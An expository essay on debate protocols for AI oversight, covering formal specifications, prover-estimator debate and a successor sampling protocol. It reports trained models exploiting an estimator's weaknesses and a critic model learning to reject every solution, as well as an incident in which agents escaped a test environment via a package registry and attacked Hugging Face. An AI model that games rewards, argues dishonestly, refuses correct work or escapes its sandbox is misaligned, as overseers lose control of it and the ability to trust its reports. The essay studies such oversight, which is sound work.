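The case for reading the whole statement weakens as specifications grow. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, argue that formal statements get their meaning from the surrounding definitions and from unwritten conventions. A theorem about a large program may also depend on descriptions of the programming language, the operating system, the hardware and the users. Suppose a specification has 1,000 definitions, and a careful reader considers each 99.9%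 likely to be right. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. The honest debater can then say only that the specification probably contains a mistake somewhere. It would say the same about a flawless specification of that size, so the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

Sometimes the debaters may be sure that there is a mistake. If a program with a safety proof keeps failing in use, something is wrong with the specification, the checker, the hardware or the assumptions about users. Without a record of what happened during a failure, the debaters have no counterexample to trace. They know there is a mistake but can't locate it, just as someone can know that a number isn't prime without knowing its factors. This meets all of Barnes and Christiano's conditions, even though every step of the proof is correct.

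The opponent still has more ways to find the flaw here than in the factoring dispute. If the intended claim is false, the proof must use the wrong definition somewhere, because otherwise it would also work with the right one. The opponent can therefore ignore every definition that the proof doesn't use. It can also generate test cases automatically. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) combines this approach with language models to check whether a formula has the same meaning as the original sentence.

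Alternatively, the opponent can write its own formal version of the claim and challenge the other side to prove that the two versions are equivalent. *Beyond Compilation* gives an idea of how hard this would be for honest debaters. Its automatic prover established equivalence for 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations and couldn't settle the other 70. A stronger prover would presumably settle more. The method also misses any misreading that both debaters share, and they are likely to share one if they are copies of the same model.

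A machine cannot settle some disputes over a specification. Natural language is often ambiguous, so two formal versions may both be reasonable readings of the same sentence. Someone then has to decide which version states the intended question.

### The dispute over formal guarantees for AI

A wider argument about proving AI systems safe also centres on how far specifications can be trusted. In 2024, Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and others proposed a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three parts: a model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the model.

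The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, where he calls for a legal ban on artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans the sale of drugs without them. As a small demonstration, his group extracted the algorithm that a neural network had learned for addition, rewrote it as ordinary code and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the network's training data.

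Kang and Kim give a reason to want proofs. An exploit, meaning a program that makes a system do something forbidden, is a witness that the system is unsafe, and anyone can check it by running it. Safety is a claim about every possible attack, so no finite list of failed attacks establishes it. Kang and Kim prove that however an AI system chooses the attacks to try, if it must stop after a computable number of them, it will wrongly pass infinitely many unsafe programs. The same limit applies to an opponent that looks for bad cases in a specification and reports finding none.

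Kang and Kim give the example of a July 2026 incident in which agents built on an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents chained together several unknown vulnerabilities and got out through the registry that supplied software packages. A proof would have prevented this only if its model of the environment had included the registry's actual behavior. Kang and Kim accept that a proof moves the risk elsewhere without removing it.

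That remaining risk is the critics' main concern. They argue that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules to reason from, and that even with such rules nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. They add that engineers have understood these limits for decades. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says he likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but that many papers claim too much for it. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not only practical. Neural networks are also hard to verify. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, the most advanced verified networks are orders of magnitude smaller than leading AI models, and the proofs cover only narrow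 properties, such as whether a small change to the input changes the output.

Defenders of formal methods reply that the limited use of these methods so far is weak evidence about the future. They argue that attackers will become much more capable, which will make testing less adequate, and that AI systems will become better at mathematics, which will make proofs easier to produce. The recent formal proofs of the Poincaré conjecture and other theorems support the claim that proofs will become easier. But these theorems concern objects that mathematicians define completely, so the proofs are little evidence that anyone can write an accurate model of a hospital or a power grid.

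The strength of each side's case depends on the system. For software that exists entirely as code, such as an arithmetic routine or a checker for succinct proofs, the specification can be short and the model can be the code itself. Hardware designers already prove properties of small parts this way and run randomised tests on the larger design.

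## Uncertain steps and debate over probabilities

A proof checker deals with steps that either follow or don't. Outside mathematics, most steps in an argument are only probably true. An engineer might be 99% sure that a sensor works in frost or that a supplier's data sheet is accurate, but can't prove either from axioms.

Suppose an argument holds only if 100 independent steps are all true. If each step is 99.99% likely, the conclusion is 99% likely, but if each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely. A judge who looks at a single step would have to tell 99% from 99.99%, which people can rarely do. The opponent is worse off than in the factoring dispute, where at least one interval contained a factor, because here there may be no mistake to find. Whichever step the opponent attacks, the other side can fairly answer that it is very probably true.

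A proof checker could confirm the multiplication, but the 99% figure comes from outside the proof. Machine checking therefore doesn't remove obfuscation from arguments like this one, because every step can look fine while the small doubts about each step together undermine the conclusion.

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments by making the opponent's job easier. The opponent only has to give reasonable probabilities for an argument's steps, rather than find the flaw.

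### The rules

The two debaters are the prover, Alice, and the estimator, Bob. As an example, suppose that a program consists of ten functions and Alice claims that it always returns the right result, which requires all ten functions to be correct. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that her claim is true. A random draw with that probability comes out "true" or "false", and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
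2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims. The debaters have already agreed on a rule for combining them, such as "true only if all the subclaims are true".
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns the result into a verdict on the claim. Alice gains if this verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
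5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. In the last round, an outside oracle gives the true answer for the remaining subclaim, and this answer replaces the random draw.

Alice's reward in each round is

weight × s × (a − p),

where p is Bob's probability, a is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false", and s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The weights grow from round to round, and the last round has a weight of 1.

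For example, suppose Bob gives the program a 20% chance of being correct, but his probabilities for the functions imply 70%. If Alice said "too low", she gains 0.5 times the weight on average. So Bob loses points if his estimate for a claim doesn't fit his estimates for its parts or, in the last round, if it doesn't fit the facts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a human judge in mind for the last round, but a program can also judge it. In the example, the judge could be a test suite that runs one function on all its permitted inputs.

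A program such as a test suite would also be unaffected by the wording of claims, which could bias a human judge. In an online discussion of the protocol, a reader asked what would happen if human judges always found negatively worded claims less probable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word a claim and its parts in ways that lead the judge to contradict himself. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. A test suite that misses certain bugs has its own bias, however, and Alice could steer the debate towards those bugs.

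### One false subclaim among ten

Now suppose the program returned a wrong result and nobody recorded the input. Both debaters know that exactly one of the ten functions has a bug, but neither knows which. Alice still claims that the program is correct.

Under the older rules, Bob would attack a sound function nine times out of ten and lose. In prover-estimator debate, he gives the program a 0% chance of being correct and each function a 90% chance. Alice has to pick a function and say whether 90% is too high or too low. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 when the function is sound and loses 0.9 when it has the bug, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She does no better by saying "too high".

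Alice could try to hide the bug further by splitting the chosen function into ten parts. The function has a one in ten chance of containing the bug, so each part has a one in a hundred chance. Bob gives each part 99%, and he is usually off by only one percentage point. With q subclaims per round, his typical error is 1/q after one round and about 1/q² after two. After six rounds with ten subclaims each, it is one in a million, which limits what Alice can usually gain. In the older kind of debate, she won because the honest debater had only a one in a million chance of reaching the false leaf.

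Bob's estimates for the functions also have to fit his 0% for the whole program. If he treated the functions as independent, a random draw would make all ten correct 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and Alice would collect a reward for the inconsistency. But Bob believes that exactly one function is faulty, and that each is equally likely to be faulty. To express this, he has to assign a probability to each of the 1,024 combinations of true and false subclaims for the ten functions.

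### Estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth

Bob's best estimates were easy to see in this example, but real subclaims differ in ways that Alice may notice. If long functions have more bugs than short ones, an estimator who assigns 90% to every function will be too optimistic about the long ones, and Alice can gain an advantage by picking those and saying "too high".

Bob therefore needs estimates that Alice cannot improve on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call his estimates indistinguishable from the truth if no test that Alice can compute tells them apart by more than a small amount δ, on average over the questions. Each test takes a question, Bob's probabilities and a set of answers to the subclaims, which are either the true answers or a random draw from Bob's probabilities. One possible test counts the bugs in long functions. If Bob's estimates pass all such tests, Alice's rewards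 for exposing errors in them are close to zero.

The proof that such a Bob exists starts with an estimator who considers every combination equally likely. If some test exposes him, we adjust his probabilities to defeat that test, and then look for another. A standard theorem about online gradient descent, a method of making many small corrections, limits the number of adjustments. The finished Bob is a circuit that can consult Alice's strategy at each gate, so he doesn't need to be vastly more powerful than she is.

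However, nobody can carry out this construction, because each adjustment requires comparing Bob's probabilities with the true answers. The theorem shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, so training has to find one by other means.

"Limited size" is also generous. In the corrected proof of July 2026, the size of Bob's circuit grows in proportion to

q · 2³ᑫ · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question, d the number of rounds and η the extra reward that a dishonest Alice might still get. The first part grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per claim:

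| Subclaims per claim (q) | Combinations (2^q) | Factor q · 2^(3q) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 128 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 163,840 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10.7 billion |

With five subclaims per claim, a tree of seven levels has 78,125 leaves. That is fewer than the factor of 163,840, which we would still have to multiply by the other terms, so checking every leaf would probably take less computation than running the estimator in the proof. The formula is an upper bound with an unknown constant, so a trained estimator might need much less. But the bound is a useful guarantee only if each claim has few subclaims and the whole argument is very large.

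The guarantee also depends on Bob being able to use what Alice knows. This assumption is reasonable if the debaters are copies of one model. But a much stronger Alice could find patterns in the subclaims that Bob can't see, and then exploit his errors even when she is lying.

### Stability

The analysis so far assumes that Bob is honest. The protocol must also protect an honest Alice from an estimator who denies a true claim. Whether it can do so depends on how sensitive her argument is to small errors.

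An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε,

probability that a draw gives the wrong conclusion ≤ ρ · ε.

A low ρ means that small errors about the subclaims cause only small errors about the conclusion. Suppose ten subclaims are all true and any one of them establishes the conclusion. A draw then gives the wrong conclusion only if it makes all ten false at once, so ρ is 1. If the conclusion needs all ten, one error overturns it. Bob can give each subclaim a 5% chance of being false and ensure that no two are ever false together. Half of the draws then contain a false subclaim, which is ten times the 5% rate for each subclaim, so ρ is 10. An argument that needs all q of its subclaims has a ρ of q, the highest possible value, and one decided by majority vote has a ρ between 1 and q.

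A quite different example of an unstable argument, from the online discussion, concerns whether the world's largest person is a man. If a random man and a random woman were about equally likely to be the larger of the two, a tiny change in the estimated probability could flip the answer.

A program with four correct functions, all needed for the conclusion, shows how the protocol protects an honest Alice. There is one round of splitting before the oracle answers. Since ρ is 4, each weight is four times the previous one, with 1/16 for the opening answer, 1/4 for the middle round and 1 for the last. If Bob honestly says 100%, Alice earns only the opening reward of 0.0625.

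If he says 0% instead, he saves himself the 0.0625 but then has to deal with the functions:

- He can admit that all four are correct. The draw then contradicts his 0%, and Alice gains 1/4 × 1 = 0.25.
- He can stay consistent by claiming that exactly one is faulty, which puts each at 75%. Alice picks any function and says "too low". The test suite finds it correct, and she gains 1 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.25.
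- He can mix the two and give each function a 10% chance of being faulty, never two at once. Alice gains 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.15 on average in the middle round and 0.10 in the last, which is again 0.25.

However Bob spreads out the lie, he loses at least 0.25 to gain 0.0625. The weights have to grow because Bob can lie for several rounds before his claims are checked against the facts, and his loss at the end must exceed all his earlier gains.

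Suppose the weights stay the same but the program has 100 functions, all correct and all needed. Bob again says 0% and claims that exactly one function is faulty, so he puts each at 99%. His estimates are consistent, and each function's estimate is off by only one percentage point. Alice earns 0.01 in total, less than the 0.0625 she would have earned if Bob had been honest. Bob therefore does better by lying, even though Alice has told the truth throughout.

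### Why honest arguments lose

Rules that favoured Alice more in this case would also favour her when she is dishonest. Suppose one of the 100 functions really has a bug that neither debater can find. Bob would give the same estimates, and this time they would be honest. In 99 debates out of 100, Alice would pick a sound function and again earn 0.01, so a trainer who looked at a single payoff could almost never tell the honest Alice from the dishonest one.

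Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore let the protocol err on the side of caution. Their theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** An honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does, if her argument is ρ-stable and she can answer every subclaim in it correctly.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy Alice chooses, there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her average reward below (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

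An Alice who lies on a fifth of the questions earns at most 80% of what an honest one can earn, plus η. The soundness result doesn't assume stability. Bob can give low probabilities to an unstable argument whether it is true or false, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by choosing one. This puts honest provers at a disadvantage, because the protocol rejects a true claim if every argument Alice can find for it is unstable.

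The trainer could allow less stable arguments by raising ρ, but the reward for honesty would then shrink rapidly. With six rounds and ten subclaims that must all hold, this reward is 1/10⁷, which is smaller than the 1/10⁶ advantage that an honest debater gets from an infallible judge in ordinary debate with the same tree.

A formal proof is an extreme case of a delicate argument, because all of its steps must hold. Prover-estimator debate is badly suited to long proofs, which a proof checker handles easily. A proof checker can be used for a delicate argument if it can check every step, while prover-estimator debate can be used when steps are uncertain if the argument survives a few errors. Neither method covers a long argument whose steps are uncertain and must all be true.

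Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that we should distrust such arguments anyway when the steps rely on fuzzy human judgement. They compare stability with the sensitivity analysis in a scientific review, which drops one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. That seems right for a review of studies but less convincing for a machine with 100 critical parts, whose safety may depend on all of them. For code, they suggest that Alice supply enough tests that the whole set is convincing even if Bob doubts any single test.

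Li and colleagues, who propose a successor, point out two further limits of the guarantee. Soundness holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on a particular one. Bob's winning strategy can also depend on Alice's in complicated ways. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice so that he can adapt. Li and colleagues consider this less stable than training in a game where honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

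### The error in the first proof

The main theorem in the original 2025 preprint was wrong. According to a footnote in the July 2026 version, the mistake came from the definition of stability, and three of the six authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed it.

The original definition limited the errors in Bob's conditional probabilities, which are his probabilities for each subclaim given the truth of the earlier ones. The corrected definition limits the errors in his marginal probabilities, which are his overall probabilities for each subclaim. These errors can be very different. For example, if ten functions are all sound but Bob is certain that exactly one is faulty, and thinks each is equally likely to be the faulty one, he gives each a 90% chance of being sound. That is off by 10 percentage points. But once he learns that the first nine are sound, he is certain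 that the tenth is faulty, which is off by 100 percentage points. The original definition therefore excludes these estimates, even though they are nearly right for each function and always lead to the wrong conclusion.

With the correction, ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in complexity theory. The basic claims still hold, but anyone relying on the 2025 text should check which definition it uses. The paper's acknowledgements thank the proof assistant Lean for rejecting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof, so proof checking played some part in the work.

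### Barnes's objection

Elizabeth Barnes, who with Paul Christiano had described the original problem, was impressed by the mathematics but wrote in a comment on the announcement that the result shouldn't be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

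Her reason was that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, since a judge can get soundness just by rejecting suspicious arguments. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the original post. A theorem that requires stable arguments is consistent with Barnes and Christiano's 2020 claim that many important decisions can't be justified with arguments small or robust enough for debate to verify.

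Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to build or because most things debaters know have a compact and stable justification. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to tell whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument contained a flaw. They would know where to look in a proof that a primality test works, because they understand the mathematics well enough to judge each lemma, but not in a list of intervals that supposedly contain no factor.

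The team behind the announcement agreed with part of this. The announcement had said that the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. One reply said that follow-up experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation and that the field needs better datasets and more studies with human participants. Barnes favoured studies in which well-trained judges have to reach the right answer very reliably, because beating a baseline by a significant margin doesn't show much.

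The writer of another reply questioned her conclusion, arguing that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not thought of them as purely a completeness problem, so the theorem should be significant news to them. The writer also asked whether her real worry was that the proof shows only that a small enough Bob exists.

Prover-estimator debate keeps long honest arguments that are stable in the sense its theorem defines, whereas a blanket rejection of long arguments would discard them. How useful this is depends on how many true claims have stable arguments, and there is hardly any evidence on that.

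The second reply also proposed a way to get some. Debaters would read a textbook proof that the judge can't see and argue about whether it uses a certain theorem. The dishonest debater can present a different, correct proof of the same result. A proof checker would accept both, so it couldn't show which one is in the book. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and it isn't obvious what would count as independent evidence for that.

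### Training language models with the protocol

Guan and Hou describe their experiment as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, as prover and estimator. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. The prover argued that a given answer was correct and split this claim into subclaims about the text.

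Larger language models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the oracle, checking the final subclaims several times and taking a majority vote. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator trained to match the oracle's answers in every iteration, and the prover trained in every fifth iteration, roughly following the schedule recommended in the theory.

The debates consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that gradually training a model with rewards that favour honesty in theory doesn't necessarily make it honest, and they argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain the failure.

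The experiment is weak evidence against the theorem, which guarantees an honest prover a reward only if it can find stable arguments and answer all of its own subclaims. A model with a billion parameters may well be unable to do either. In runs without training, some estimators couldn't follow the format, and a few episodes appeared to have perfect scores because the estimator hadn't given a valid probability. The setup also differed from a real debate because the estimator learned from the oracle's verdicts on subclaims, which would be unavailable or impractical to obtain in the cases debate is meant for. But the result does support the worry that training may never find a good estimator even when one exists.

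A separate team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to debate competition mathematics under simpler rules, with a proposer, a critic and no probabilities. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic, which was rewarded only for rejections, learned to attack every solution in harsh terms, and a weaker model acting as judge rejected more and more correct ones. Prover-estimator rules should discourage this behaviour, at least for stable arguments, because an estimator who gave every correct solution a low probability would lose reward to any prover who said "too low". The team used a single random seed and did not test such rules.

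## How much redundancy an argument needs

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to assign good probabilities to subclaims he may not understand, and training may never teach him to. Bob's task is easier in the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026. He either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to single errors, or picks a subclaim at random for the debate to continue from, so he never has to know which subclaim is false.

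### A majority of papers

Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of the 99 published papers on a topic are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that she is wrong about it is at least 17/66, or just over a quarter.

If Alice names only 50 papers, checking one at random has a 2% chance of finding the single error that would overturn the majority. Bob doesn't have to check all 50, because the protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

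| Papers Alice names (of 99) | Wrong papers needed to overturn the majority | ρ | Bob's chance of finding one in a single pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

Here ρ is the first column divided by the second, the same stability number as in prover-estimator debate. Bob's chance is 1/ρ. Li and colleagues use a share of exactly two thirds and a threshold of exactly one half, which gives a ρ of 4 and a chance of 1/4.

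### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the number of rounds d, a limit on ρ, and a simple rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into q subclaims and says of each whether it is true or false. Under the agreed rule, these answers must lead to her claim, or she loses.
3. Bob computes how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above the limit, Alice loses.
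4. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same computation. Alice has to defend her answer to it, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. After d rounds, the judge checks the last subclaim directly. Alice wins if her answer was right.

An honest Bob only has to solve an optimisation problem and draw random numbers, so an ordinary program could take his place. If he knows which subclaim is false, he can pick it directly. An honest Alice wins whichever subclaim he picks, as long as her argument stays within the limit and she can answer every subclaim correctly.

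### The linear program behind Bob's choice

In a majority vote all the papers count equally, so Bob can pick among them with equal probability. In most arguments, some subclaims matter more than others. Suppose a finding holds if the dataset is genuine and at least two of three analyses of it are right, and Alice says all four subclaims are true.

A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse the conclusion. The smallest ones here are the dataset alone and any two of the analyses. The *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument is the largest total weight that we can place on sensitive blocks without any subclaim carrying more than 1:

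maximise Σ w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

We can give the dataset a weight of 1 and each of the three pairs of analyses a weight of 1/2. Each analysis belongs to two pairs, so the weights of its pairs sum to exactly 1. The total weight is 2.5.

Every linear program of this kind has a partner, its dual. In this case the dual puts weights on the subclaims:

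minimise Σ t_i, where every t_i ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, the weights of the subclaims in B add up to at least 1.

A weight of 1 on the dataset and 1/2 on each analysis meets these conditions, and the total is again 2.5. The best values of the two programs are always equal, so neither total can be improved.

Bob gets his probabilities by dividing the dual weights by their sum. He picks the dataset 40% of the time and each analysis 20% of the time. If the finding is false, either the dataset is fake or at least two analyses are wrong, and either way he has at least a 40% chance of picking a false subclaim. If he picked each of the four subclaims with equal probability, he would find a fake dataset only 25% of the time, and Alice would do best to lie about the dataset.

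The weights in the first program give Alice's best strategy for hiding a lie. If she lies about the dataset 40% of the time and about each pair of analyses 20% of the time, every subclaim has a 40% chance of being false, so Bob can't do better by changing his probabilities.

The measure comes from the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read. According to *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026), it dates from a 2013 paper by Tal. Ordinary block sensitivity allows only whole-number weights, so it counts blocks that don't overlap. In this example it is 2. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing blocks and the second as hitting them.

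Bob can support an objection with a solution to the first program. For the argument with 50 papers, he gives each paper a weight of 1, since each one is a sensitive block by itself. The total is 50, and the judge only has to check the blocks and add up the weights. Finding a solution can be harder than checking it, because the dual has one condition for every sensitive block, and 99 subclaims have 2⁹⁹ subsets. For a majority vote, the solution is obvious from symmetry, but for a complicated rule, computing it might be infeasible.

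### Why one run catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ

Suppose Alice is defending a false claim, and her answers to the subclaims lead to it under the agreed rule. Reversing exactly the answers she got wrong gives the true answers, which lead to the opposite conclusion. Her wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block.

In the dual solution, every sensitive block has weight at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, since otherwise Bob would have objected and won. So the chance that he picks one of his opponent's wrong answers is at least 1/ρ. When he does, she has to defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies to the next round. After d rounds, the chance that she has lost or must defend a false leaf before the judge is at least 1/ρᵈ.

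The proof doesn't limit Alice's computing power, and it doesn't matter whether either debater knows where the flaw is.

With 99 subclaims per claim and three rounds, the tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If ρ is 4, a single run has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim. After 191 runs, each with one check by the judge, the chance of having caught it is at least 95%.

The protocol doesn't help with the obfuscated logic argument. It splits each claim into two subclaims, both of which must hold, so ρ is 2 and the argument would satisfy a limit of 4. But the debate has ten rounds, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, exactly the number of leaves, so Bob does no better than by guessing. The protocol saves work only to the extent that ρ is smaller than the number of subclaims per claim.

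Repeated runs also need a very reliable judge. If the judge is right about 97% of leaves and its mistakes are independent, an honest Alice has only a 0.3% chance of winning all 191 runs. The trainer would have to compare loss rates instead. An honest Alice would lose 3% of runs and a dishonest one at least 4.5%, and it takes roughly 1,800 runs to tell these apart with a 5% risk of error either way. A machine verifier that makes no mistakes on leaves avoids these extra runs.

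### What improves on prover-estimator debate

The protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee applies to every question instead of an average over many. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for each debater, the best choice whatever the other does. Bob no longer has to adapt to Alice or match her abilities.

He also doesn't need a joint distribution over all combinations of answers. With q = 99 subclaims per claim, the factor q · 2³ᑫ in the earlier bound on the estimator's size is about 10⁹¹, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that q stays small.

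However, honesty is Alice's best strategy only if she can find an argument within the limit. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim and the limit is 4. If Alice reports this truthfully, she loses at once. If she exaggerates and names 66, she is wrong about 16, and Bob misses the errors 76% of the time. If she is arguing for the wrong answer, she can exaggerate by saying that 66 papers don't support the claim. She is then wrong about 17, and Bob misses the errors 74% of the time. If Alice is trained on single runs, she learns to exaggerate and gets almost no signal about which answer is right. Repeated runs would catch both exaggerations but wouldn't settle the question.

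A winning honest strategy is also of little use if training doesn't find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who don't know the judge's rules and have to learn them from one verdict at a time. They construct cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The paper also shows that, for any constant c > 1, there are problems on which the best cooperating debaters make c mistakes with a perfect judge but at least on the order of c × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels add only slightly more than k mistakes.

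A proof checker avoids much of this difficulty because its rules are public, so the debaters don't have to infer them from verdicts, although they still have to find the proofs.

### The matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol of this kind can use substantially fewer queries. In the proof, they make the checker's job as easy as they can. Bob is honest and works with the judge as a single checker, which sees Alice's entire tree and can question her freely. But it can find out whether a leaf is true only by querying the judge's oracle.

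Suppose that every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. For any checker that makes at most m queries, there is then a second oracle that reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρᵈ. A checker that has to be right with probability at least 1 − ε under either oracle therefore needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) · ρᵈ

queries. For three rounds, a ρ of 4 and an error rate of 5%, that is at least 58. The sampling protocol needs 191 for a 95% chance of catching a lie, so a better protocol could save at most a constant factor.

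For example, suppose a random 17 of the 66 papers are wrong, so that the claim is false. Each paper the checker reads has a 26% chance of being wrong, so a checker that reads two has at most a 52% chance of finding an error. If it doesn't find one, it has seen exactly what it would have seen if all 66 had been correct. In a deeper tree, the errors can be in a similar block below each false subclaim, and the chance of finding one shrinks by a factor of ρ with each level.

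The bound applies only when the leaves are all different questions. If 99 necessary subclaims all reduced to the same question, one query would settle them. The bound also counts Bob's queries. In the 2024 protocol with full transcripts, the judge needs only one query, but Bob has to go through all qᵈ leaves to find the one to dispute.

Li and colleagues see two possible ways around the bound. One is a protocol that lets Bob exploit the limits of Alice's computing power, which might work because he can solve the same problems as she can. The proof allows her any strategy, regardless of those limits. The other is to drop the assumption that the judge is a black box.

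### Machine judges with and without readable code

Suppose the debaters can run a simulator but can't see its code, and each leaf of the 970,299-leaf tree takes an hour to simulate. If ρ is 4 in every round, the 191 runs take about eight days. If all 99 subclaims must hold in every round, ρ is 99, and any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 873,000 hours, or about a century. The simulator's only possible advantages over a human judge here are greater speed and consistency.

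Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against individual judges' mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the work of checking a delicate argument. An argument with ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10. If three people judge each step and all agree, it takes two wrong answers about the same step to overturn the conclusion, which raises ρ to 1.5 for each step and 15 for the whole argument. A deterministic simulator repeats the same answer, so asking it again doesn't even protect against mistakes.

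Redundancy in the system itself works better. A bridge that collapses if any one of its ten cables breaks has a ρ of 10. If the bridge can lose any two cables and still stand, a false claim that it is safe must be wrong about at least three cables, and ρ falls to 3.3. Adding spare parts to a system may therefore make its safety argument easier to check, even if the argument is no shorter.

The lower bound no longer applies when the debaters can read the simulator's code. Suppose Alice claims that a beam holds at each of 1,000 loads from 1 to 1,000 kilograms. If the simulator is a black box, the checker needs at least 900 runs to be right 95% of the time. But if Alice can prove from the code that the computed stress always rises with the load, the checker needs only one run, at 1,000 kilograms.

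The judge can also use the polynomial methods that exploit a program's formula, provided someone has done the full computation. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a limit for black boxes. No succinct argument can certify every computation that queries a random oracle, even if the prover and verifier exchange messages and the prover has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues explain the intuition that if the result depends on every oracle answer, the verifier would have to check them all.

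Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the hope that every relevant problem either depends precisely on each subclaim, like a mathematical proof, or rests on a lot of noisy evidence, like an empirical finding. Many arguments contain both kinds of claim, so debaters could supply Lean proofs for the mathematical subclaims and debate only the fuzzier ones. Since the checker verifies every line, a proof with a million necessary steps would contribute to ρ only as a single leaf.

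## Empirical claims and evidence the checker can only sample

Many of the subclaims that debaters can't prove rest on observations. Suppose Alice claims that more than half of the 10,000 households in a town have a working smoke alarm. She has a record for each household, and 5,500 of the records list a working alarm. A proof checker can confirm that 5,500 is more than half of 10,000, and a succinct proof could do the same for a much more complicated analysis of the records. But neither can establish whether the alarm at a particular address works, because someone has to go there and press the test button.

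A machine verifier can make some observations itself, for example by querying a database, reading a sensor or running a simulator. If it has no rules for working out the answers, it can only repeat the observations, as a person doing a door-to-door survey would have to.

### Checking a few records

If most households don't have a working alarm, at least 500 of Alice's records are wrong, which is 5% of the total. A judge who revisits 59 random households finds at least one wrong record with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. The same number of visits would be enough for a city of ten million households, as long as a false claim still meant that at least 5% of the records were wrong.

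A narrower majority is much harder to check:

| Households Alice reports with an alarm | Wrong records needed for a false majority | Chance that 59 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,500 | 500 | 95% | 59 |
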